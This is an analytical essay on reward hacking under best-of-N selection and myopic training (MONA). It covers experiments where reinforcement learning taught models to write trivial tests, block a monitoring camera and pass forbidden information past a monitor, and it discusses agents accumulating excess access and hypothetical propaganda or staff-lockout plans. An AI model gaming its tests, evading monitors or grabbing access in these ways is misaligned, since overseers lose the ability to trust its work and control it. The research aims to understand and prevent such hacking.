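Farquhar and colleagues prove their theorem about incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects. Some nodes are decisions, and others are utilities, the quantities the agent maximizes. An agent has a *control incentive* on a node if it could get more utility by controlling that node directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the node to a utility.

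For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, every later reward is a utility. Its action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on each later state. For a MONA agent, the only utilities at a given step are the immediate reward and the approval for that step. Later states still depend on the action but don't affect either utility, so the agent's control incentives don't extend beyond the present step.

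When best-of-N is used on single answers, the only decision is which draft to return and the only utility is that draft's score, so the choice cannot increase utility by influencing what the programmer does afterwards. This holds for any N, because N does not appear in the diagram. Selection still favours drafts that mislead the evaluator, just as a MONA agent has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

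The theorem concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour. An agent can still set up a hack by accident if the set-up step scores well for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidental hacks to be much less dangerous than hacks that the training actively searches for. A longer horizon also doesn't always produce higher rewards. They describe a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the path that is better over two steps goes badly on the third.

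### Writing tests and blocking cameras

For the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and a frozen copy of it graded them for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The main reward for its solution was the share of those tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used identical rewards and ten random seeds each, and differed only in the horizon. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompts told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

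After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better code, but ordinary reinforcement learning was already producing narrower tests. On a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of every word in a string, all its test inputs were single words or empty. After about 500 steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test was a list already in order, and the solution returned its input unchanged. MONA's solution sorted the list. Ordinary reinforcement learning finished with the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests kept out of training.

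A trivial test can be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided trivial tests. When Filan asked about this, Lindner said that the grading model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. So the short horizon removed the reason to write easy tests, and the slightly higher scores probably led the model to write thorough ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the same difference in scores was too small to matter, because the test-writing reward had only a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

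The camera experiment isolates the horizon more cleanly because it involves no language model and no sampling. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 points per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole. The hack is to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in. For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues used the value of each state under a policy that does the task as intended, with varying amounts of random noise.

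The researchers used value iteration, a standard method, to compute the exact best behaviour for each horizon from 1 step to the full 50. At every horizon the agent takes the top-ranked move from the same small set, so the strength of selection at each step stays the same and only the ranking changes. With a horizon of one step, the agent never learned to block the camera. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more of the starting positions. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise it performed well without hacking at some horizons. When they changed the boxes so that it took two or three to block the camera, longer horizons became safe as well.

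This is good evidence that a short horizon can prevent multi-step hacks without weak selection, because the one-step agent optimized as hard as possible and had no base distribution to stay near. However, the result depends on approval from a policy that was already doing the right thing, which real overseers can only approximate.

The result was the same with neural networks. In the released data, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, and MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a network that always hacked, which unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. MONA therefore does not work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

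In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to pass forbidden information to a later step without alerting a monitor, and MONA did not. A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected a long horizon to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, such as hinting at their limits in comments, but settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Training with a long horizon therefore doesn't always find the multi-step strategies it rewards.

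Farquhar and colleagues did not test weak selection as an alternative. They are doubtful about methods that keep a policy close to its starting point, partly because that distance isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is. Lindner was more neutral about quantilizers when Filan asked. He saw no theoretical reason to prefer either quantilizers or MONA, since each has a setting that trades safety against performance, and he wanted to see an experimental comparison.

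### Hacks that need only one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and in the test-writing experiment the model sometimes hard-coded the expected results. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty on long code. That penalty probably made the multi-step hack worse under ordinary reinforcement learning, because a program that returns its input unchanged is shorter than one that sorts it. Flattery is another single-step hack. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model can get higher reward by agreeing in every reply, without any planning.

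For best-of-N, this limit matters more than the protection. When the outputs are single answers and the evaluator only reads them, every possible hack is a single-step hack. The short horizon explains why there are no multi-step hacks, but not how often single-step hacks occur.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as developers usually practise it, also has this kind of horizon. Lindner pointed out to Filan that it is already close to MONA, because it optimizes one response at a time for a rater's approval. If best-of-N turns out to be safer, the horizon can't be the reason.

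The protection also depends on the size of the step. A single answer may be one sentence or a program of 10,000 lines, and a longer output has more places for a hack and more for the evaluator to check. Lindner advises choosing the largest step within which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He suggested, for example, letting an agent work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is sensible, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that nobody may know how short a safe step is for strongly superhuman systems.

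### When the score depends on observed outcomes

MONA's other main limit is that it depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment, but had a frozen copy of the model complete the task from each of the agent's first steps, and used the reward for the resulting decision as approval. The optimization was still myopic, since no reward from the agent's own later step counted towards its first. But the multi-step hack returned. The agent soon learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of its summary, which swayed the frozen copy's decision.

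They list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The following table gives the best-of-N counterpart of each, using the programmer's drafts.

| Source of the approval | Counterpart in best-of-N | Later effects that can help a draft win |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer imagines finishing the task personally | The programmer asks whether she could finish the job from this draft | Those she could bring about herself |
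| Overseer judges how useful the action is | The programmer reads the draft and scores it | Those she foresees |
| Stronger predictor | A prediction market ranks the drafts | Those the traders foresee, even by means she would reject |
| Simulation in which the overseer continues | She tries out each draft on a copy of her computer | Those that come from nudging her next actions |
| Simulation in which the AI continues | An agent carries out each draft on a copy of her computer | Anything the copy reproduces |
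| Real outcomes | An agent carries out each draft for real | Anything that raises the final score |

Developers often score code by running it, which moves best-of-N towards the bottom of the table. Suppose the evaluator runs each of 16 memory fixes for a simulated month and counts the memory alarms. One script fixes nothing but raises the alarm threshold on the first day, so it sets off the fewest alarms and gets the best score. A person reading the script might wonder why a memory fix changes the alarm settings, but the evaluator only counts alarms. In the theorem's terms, the path from the draft to its score now runs through every state of the computer during that month, so selection favours scripts that control those states.

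The model wrote a single output, so by the definition above this is a single-step hack. But the script's preparation on the first day improves its results for the rest of the month, and the score includes that improvement. The horizon is therefore the month that the evaluator observes. Like best-of-16 on whole agent runs, best-of-16 scored this way combines weak selection with a long horizon, and its main protection is the cap of 16. A two-second run against hidden tests in a sealed environment is much less worrying, because it leaves little time for preparation to improve the score.

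Few researchers have tested approval that is neither perfect nor copied from outcomes. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled behaviour in the camera task, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

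### Whether a trained model will plan anyway

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically. If approval reflects the long-run usefulness of an action, a model can earn more approval by predicting the action's long-run effects. In the extreme case, approval equals the total future reward that the best possible policy would collect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the myopic agent then learns a policy that is also optimal under ordinary reinforcement learning, and if the reward has a loophole, that policy will exploit it.

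Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, is an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The book will contain pro-AI propaganda, but the overseer approves, either because the imagined propaganda is persuasive or because the book looks likely to sell. Although each paragraph is rewarded separately, the training has favoured a plan that spans the whole book.

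Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, toward whatever earns slightly more reward now. The scenario seems to start with a model that already plans against its overseer, and myopic training doesn't push a model toward such planning.

Filan replied with a case that doesn't require such a plan. An AI that designs chemicals happens to find one that makes people slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer predicts that he will like the result and approves, and training pushes the model towards stronger versions. Lindner asked how likely this case was but had no other rebuttal. He said the problem was that the approval depended on the future outcome.

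Filan and Lindner agreed that this happens when an overseer foresees the payoff from a hack but not what is wrong with the means. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff gives the hack no extra approval, and one who foresees both the payoff and the means will object. Lindner thought foreseeing only the payoff would be rare when a person thinks a plan through, and more likely with a prediction market. Filan added the case of an AI that sets up a company or a program to pursue some target, where the overseer can correctly expect success without seeing how it will come about. The evaluator that ranks five-year plans by forecast downtime has the same weakness, since it predicts the benefit of locking out the staff but has no way to object to the lockout.

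Lindner's reply about gradual training is plausible for models that don't yet have long-term goals of their own, but it helps less with models that do. Farquhar and colleagues concede that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Best-of-N is more vulnerable to this than MONA because it does no training and can't weaken a tendency the base model already has. If a model writes all 16 drafts to serve the same long-term goal, the evaluator can reject the drafts in which the goal shows, but one of the others will still reach the programmer.

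## What happens to hacking when N grows

Raising N strengthens selection but keeps the horizon short, because the evaluator scores single answers whether it picks from 4 drafts or 60,000. If reward hacking increases with N, a short horizon is not enough to prevent it. In most experiments hacking does increase, but the N at which it starts to matter varies enormously with the hack and the evaluator.

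### How rare the hack is

Suppose that one kind of hack always gets the highest score, and that each draft contains it with probability p. Best-of-N avoids the hack only if all N drafts do, so it returns the hack with probability

1 − (1−p)ᴺ

| Base rate p | log₂(1/p) | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
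| 1% | 6.6 bits | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 0.16% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 0.0016% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

At N = 100, a hack with a base rate of 1% is selected 63% of the time and a one-in-a-million hack 0.01% of the time, even though the evaluator is equally wrong about both and the horizon is the same.

If each sample has probability p of containing a particular hack, the hack becomes likely once N approaches 1/p, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits of selection. Whether selection counts as weak therefore depends on the hack. Best-of-100 applies at most 6.6 bits, far too few to bring out an exploit that needs 20. But 6.6 bits are more than enough to bring out flattery if one draft in ten flatters the reader and the evaluator scores flattery highly.

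The assumption that the hack always scores highest is a worst case. In practice a good draft sometimes outscores it, and a larger N produces more good drafts as well as more hacks. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

### Measuring the decline

Testing this on people would take a huge number of fresh judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true value. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, the proxy picked the best of N, and the gold model scored the winner.

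As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the gold score follows

d(a − bd)

where an ordinary draft scores zero, and a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. At d = a/b the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then ran best-of-60,000 to test it. The formula predicted the result well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

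The decline is slow as N increases because KL divergence grows only with log N. If the peak came at 4 nats (N ≈ 150), for example, half of the peak gain would remain at N ≈ 310,000, and best-of-N would become worse than a single draft only beyond N ≈ 24 million. The gain is an average, so a hack that appears in 0.01% of answers would barely change it.

Larger proxies were more robust, with b falling smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also about the same. These results cover only two model sizes, but they suggest that a more capable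 base model does not overoptimize faster.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true for extremely long ones. If the proxy were instead the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would partly favour answers with lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warned that the trends might break down for models that are.

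The experiment counts a hack as a success if both the proxy and the gold model score it highly, so it can't detect answers that only appear to be what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the role of training data more closely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the largest dataset held 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain over the base model grows roughly as

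√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. This fitted their data closely, both for best-of-N and for direct reweighting of the answers. Since K grows with log N, the useful N should grow no faster than the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Beyond that, extra drafts add risk without adding gain. More data is a slow remedy. To double the gain that the data can support, log M has to quadruple, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

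### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the model against the same proxies with reinforcement learning. The reward covered a single answer, so the horizon was as short as in best-of-N. The gold score again rose and then fell, following d(a − b log d).

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same effect. For best-of-N, the divergence grows with log N. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have changed. On a plot of gold score against KL divergence, reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve the answers and overoptimize more slowly.

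Most of this difference disappears when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but later peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-N. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal.

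Adding a KL penalty to the training raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

These results suggest that a short horizon doesn't protect against reward hacking, since both methods had one and both overoptimized. At a given proxy score, best-of-N answers have a higher gold score early on, but that lead doesn't last. An average gold score can't show whether filtering and training differ in the rare hacks they produce.

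### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N, on problems with right and wrong answers, as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-N succeeds when the right answer scores higher.

Going from one draft to two improves accuracy exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. At large N, typical answers no longer matter, and the result depends on which group has more extreme scores. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If the right answers have a higher mean but the wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at around

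N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²]

This number is extremely sensitive to the spread. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the right answers have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | How often a right answer beats a wrong one | N* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 |
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |

The formula only roughly predicts the N at which accuracy starts to fall. But it shows why a standard test of reward models, which measures how often they prefer the better of two answers, is a poor guide to how they perform at large N. Two reward models that score 71% and 74% on this test seem almost equally good, yet one could fail at ten drafts while the other still works at a hundred thousand.

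*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true value, past some threshold, while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. This definition also covers tasks without right and wrong answers. The paper compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item.

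The average true value changes direction at most once as N grows, according to a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Despite its title, the theorem does not imply that every evaluator eventually fails.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it covers any bounded true value. Suppose a draft is good if its score lies between the 50th and 70th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and worthless otherwise. The chance of returning a good draft is then 26% for best-of-2, 11% for best-of-10, 68% for best-of-200 and less than 1% for best-of-5,000. The conclusion holds if the true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. Real evaluators may often meet this condition, but a developer who sees steady improvement up to N = 200 can't conclude that the improvement will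 continue.

### How much damage large N does in practice

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 drafts, or 13 bits, on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MATH (competition problems) and the maths and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to an ordinary draft, when selecting among drafts from Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model. The second number in each cell is for inference-time pessimism, a more cautious selection method.

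| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The margins of error are about one point for GSM8K, four for MATH and five or six for MMLU, so many of the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned its setting but fixed N at 8,192.

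The differences between reward models are much larger. With OASST as the evaluator, best-of-8,192 was less accurate on grade-school maths than a single answer, while with Llama-RM it clearly helped on all three tasks. The horizon and N were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the contrast. A gain at N = 8,192 doesn't rule out hacking, however, because accuracy may have been even higher at a smaller N.

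Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, ran similar tests with N from 1 to 1,024, using three other base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They also included AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a separate reward model's score treated as the true value. On both kinds of task, as N grew, the answers typically improved and then got worse while the proxy score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. These experiments establish that the effect is common, but they all used small models, so they don't establish the N at which it would appear with the much stronger models and evaluators of late 2026.

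### Remedies that limit selection

In ordinary best-of-N, a larger N makes it more likely that a good draft is available, but it also raises the limit on how strongly selection can favour the evaluator's mistakes. Several remedies separate these two effects.

Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method never returns a draft that scores below a threshold. Above the threshold, a draft's chance of being returned is proportional to how far its score exceeds it. The method can raise a draft's probability by at most a fixed factor, which depends on a caution setting, not N, so extra drafts can't push performance below a guaranteed level. In the GSM8K tests with OASST, accuracy kept rising with N under this method but fell under best-of-N. Sriraman and Block's rule of picking at random from a fixed top fraction has a similar effect.

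Limiting selection stopped the decline while the base model, the evaluator and the horizon stayed the same. This is fairly direct evidence for the weak-selection explanation.

Caution is a disadvantage when the evaluator is right. Hsu and colleagues found that the pessimistic method often stopped improving early, and they proposed adjusting the caution to each prompt. Their method selects cautiously if many drafts score close to the maximum and more boldly if high scores are rare. They call the first case "heavy-tailed", which is not the usual meaning of the term. In their tests, the method reached higher accuracy than constant caution and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N.

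The bold setting is a safety concern because a rare draft with a very high score may be an excellent answer or an exploit, and the distribution of scores doesn't show which. Hsu and colleagues describe the evaluator's quality by its average error, which can be small even if the evaluator is badly wrong about one rare kind of draft.

Other remedies use some information about the true value. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the N at which true value peaks. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks among the drafts at random but favours those with higher scores. In one test, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. From about 50 drafts onwards, tuned soft selection gave roughly 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small proxies on comparisons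 with 25% of the labels wrong. Some of these proxies were useful up to a threshold, but where a proxy always conflicted with the true value, the best setting was no selection.

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine the judgments of four small language models to select among drafts. They used 200 GSM8K questions with known answers to set each model's weight. The table gives average accuracy on the remaining questions, with 20 to 200 drafts to select from.

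| Model writing the drafts | Single draft | Best ordinary best-of-N | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The gains over best-of-N are modest and vanish for the strongest model. Wang and colleagues explain that as the number of evaluators grows, accuracy can approach 100% if their errors are independent, but levels off if the errors are correlated. An exploit that fools every model in the pool would still be selected.

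### Where the theories disagree

Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the best choice of N, but Sriraman and Block later proved that a well-chosen N makes it essentially optimal. Both results can be true because they measure success differently.

Huang and colleagues measure the average true value of the returned answer. Let ε be the evaluator's typical error (root mean square) on ordinary drafts, with scores from 0 to 1. Because best-of-N makes no draft more than N times as likely, its average error after selection is at most √N·ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the result then falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

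C/N + √N·ε

Here C measures how well the base model already covers the good answers. If the comparison policy always answers correctly and the base model does so 5% of the time, C is 20. The C/N term is the loss from not finding a good draft, and it shrinks as N grows. The √N·ε term is the loss from hacking. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the total is smallest near N = 250. At N = 10,000 the hacking term alone reaches 1, the whole range of scores, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

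Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss does grow like √N·ε. In the worst case, even the best N leaves a loss of about (C·ε²)^(1/3), while their pessimistic method achieves √(C·ε²). With the numbers above, these losses are 0.13 and 0.045.

Sriraman and Block instead measure both the win rate and the evaluator's error by comparison with ordinary drafts. They argue that this is closer to practice, since developers usually train and test reward models on comparisons and never observe a numerical true value. On this measure, the pessimistic method can do far worse than their own rule of picking from a fixed top fraction.

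The disagreement comes from rare drafts that matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues' difficult cases depend on these drafts, because a few severe errors can lower an average substantially. The same errors hardly change a win rate, which counts a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one as one loss each. When answers are simply right or wrong, the average and the win rate agree, and best-of-N with a good N is near-optimal on both. This may be why pessimism had no clear overall advantage in the maths tests.

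Sriraman and Block's measure is probably better for everyday helpfulness, but the average true value is more relevant to safety because it reflects how bad the worst answers are. Hacking grows with N in both analyses.

### When a few bits are too many

A simple calculation shows how soon the trade-off can turn. Suppose the evaluator ranks ordinary drafts correctly, and their true value rises evenly from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A hack with base rate p always wins, and returning it costs L compared with the best ordinary draft. For small p and fairly large N, the average true value is about

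1 − 1/N − L·N·p

which is highest at N = 1/√(pL). With p = one in a million and L = 1, meaning that the hack is merely worthless, the best N is 1,000, or ten bits. That is half the number of bits needed to make the hack likely. At that point only one answer in a thousand is a hack, but further drafts already do more harm than good, since there is so little left to gain from finding a better one.

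If the hack is 100 times as harmful, the best N falls to 100. If it also appears in 1% of drafts, the best N is 1, so any selection makes the result worse.

For single answers, weak selection explains why best-of-16 rarely returns a hack that the base model almost never writes. It does not explain good behaviour when hacks are common, because four bits of selection are enough to pick out a hack that appears in one draft in ten. Safety then depends on whether the evaluator recognizes the hack. The short horizon does not protect against either kind of hack, because both take a single step.

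## Selection repeated over many steps, with feedback between them

The cap of 16 on best-of-16 applies to one selection, but an agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose the programmer's agent needs 50 steps to fix her script. She can let it complete 16 runs and keep the best one, or have it propose 16 actions at every step and carry out only the best. In both cases the model writes 800 actions. Choosing among whole runs keeps the cap at 16, while choosing at every step raises it to 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

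### How the cap multiplies

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given everything that happened before, and of the computer's responses. Selecting at each step doesn't change how the computer responds to an action. It multiplies the probability of each action by at most N, so after T steps

π(run) / p(run) ≤ Nᵀ

where p is the probability without selection and π the probability with it. KL divergence adds up over the steps instead of multiplying, so it can reach

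T · (log N − (N−1)/N)

For best-of-16 at each of 50 steps, this is about 92 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16 on whole runs. To reach 92 nats by choosing among whole runs, the programmer would need about 10⁴⁰ runs.

Both figures are upper limits. A run becomes 2²⁰⁰ times as likely only if every action in it ranks at the very top. But selection can produce a very unusual run from ordinary actions. Suppose the agent can request either the access it needs or slightly more at each step, and the base model requests slightly more half the time. The evaluator scores the broader request a little higher because an action with more access is less likely to fail.

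Without selection, the agent would make the broader request at all 50 steps about once in 10¹⁵ runs. If the programmer picks the run with the highest total score out of 16, that run makes about 31 broader requests, compared with 25 in an average run. If she uses best-of-16 at every step, the agent makes all 50 broader requests in 99.9% of runs. A monitor that flags unusual actions would flag none of these, because the base model takes each of them half the time.

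Real agents' choices are less independent than this. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, describes attempted exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more, though none earned reward. An agent that has started such a plan will probably continue it without selection. The plan is then rare mostly because its first few steps are rare, and selection at the later steps does little to make it more likely.

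A developer who wants to select during a run and still keep the overall cap at 16 has to divide that factor among the steps. An even split over 50 steps lets each action become only 5.7% more likely, so a quantilizer could discard no more than the worst 5% of actions at each step. The developer could instead use best-of-16 at one fixed step, or best-of-2 at four, and not select at the others.

### Harms that are worse together

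Selection can also build up across sessions. If total harm is the sum of the harms from each session, a cap on each session is enough, because expected total harm is then at most N times what the base model would cause. The guarantee is weaker when several faults do much more damage together than separately.

Suppose the programmer's company has three backup servers, and a model configures each one in a separate session. In 5% of sessions, the base model writes a configuration with a flaw that makes the backup useless. The company loses its data only if all three servers have the flaw, which would happen about once in 8,000 times if the sessions are independent. Suppose also that the evaluator scores the flawed configuration highest, perhaps because it is shorter. Best-of-16 then selects it 56% of the time, and all three backups fail 18% of the time. Each session stays within the cap of a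 16-fold increase, but the chance that all three backups fail is about 1,400 times as high.

The backups protect against the base model's mistakes because those mistakes rarely coincide. They protect much less against the evaluator's mistakes, because the same evaluator overrates the same flaw in every session, and so on all three servers, even if nobody knows in advance which flaw it is.

Memory can also make episodes correlated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play Wordle with the solution hidden where they could find it. Each model played 20 series of ten games and remembered the earlier games in a series. Models often needed several games to discover the hack, but once they had used it, they were much more likely to use it again. A developer who tested only single games with no memory would therefore underestimate how much models hack in a long series.

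### Which part of the protection comes from the horizon

Some of the safety that people attribute to a short horizon comes from the limit it places on accumulated selection. A single best-of-16 answer is selected once, with at most four bits of selection. An agent that uses best-of-16 at each of 50 steps can accumulate up to 200 bits. Comparing the two therefore varies the amount of selection as well as the horizon.

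In the example of the broader requests, the evaluator scored each action only on whether it was likely to succeed, with no credit for later steps, so the scoring was as short-sighted as in MONA. The agent still accumulated far more access than it needed, because the broader request scored slightly higher every time. Short-sighted scoring did not prevent this, but stopping after one step would have.

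Short-sighted scoring protects against hacks whose early steps bring no immediate benefit. Suppose a hack needs five preparatory actions and a sixth that collects the reward. The base model takes each action with probability 10% once it has taken the previous ones. The table assumes that short-sighted scores neither favour nor penalize the preparation, and that far-sighted scores rank each preparatory action highest.

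| Selection | Do scores count later gains? | Chance of the complete hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in a million |
| Best-of-16 on whole runs | Yes | 16 in a million |
| Best-of-16 at every step | No | 8 in a million |
| Best-of-16 at every step | Yes | 29% |

The last two rows have the same cap and number of candidates and differ only in the horizon. The hack is about 36,000 times as likely with the long horizon. No limit on accumulated selection can account for that difference. The one-step agent in Farquhar and colleagues' camera experiment shows the same effect.

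However, best-of-16 on whole runs also keeps this hack rare, even though it selects over a long horizon. Either weak selection or a short horizon is enough to keep a hack of this kind rare, and the danger comes from combining strong accumulated selection with a long horizon.

### What feedback can add

Even without any selection, an agent has an advantage over best-of-N, because it sees the result of one action before choosing the next. Control theorists call this closed-loop control, and a lawn sprinkler with a moisture sensor is a simple example. A sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, because it acts without observing the system it controls.

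Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help. They measured uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, in bits, so a fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit. Their result is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that an open-loop controller can remove. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's choice C, which is the number of bits the controller has gathered about the state. Each of those bits lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum.

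Their simplest example is a system that is either 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without looking doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A controller that looks first can flip a 1 and leave a 0, so the system always ends at 0. The uncertainty removed then equals the information gathered. If the controller could set the system to 0 directly, it wouldn't need to look. The value of feedback therefore depends on which actions are available.

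In another of their examples, the system is chaotic, so small errors grow at every step. If errors double each time, a controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step just to keep the system where it is.

The limit is often loose. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment, defines the open-loop term as the best result from any starting distribution, which may be much better than an open-loop controller could achieve from the actual one. The limit also covers only one round of observation and action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points to separate results for repeated rounds.

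For language-model agents, the theorem supports treating feedback as a source of optimization in its own right and suggests that the amount of feedback matters. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, while the output of a terminal command can carry thousands. This does not mean that ten pass-or-fail results can add at most ten bits of reward hacking.

Entropy measures how predictable the final state is, and a predictable state can be a bad one. A computer that always ends up with its alarms disabled has as little entropy as one that always ends up repaired. A small amount of information can also have a large effect by other measures. An agent that learns a 50-bit password may then be able to write a million-bit file to a server, which it almost certainly couldn't have done by guessing the password.

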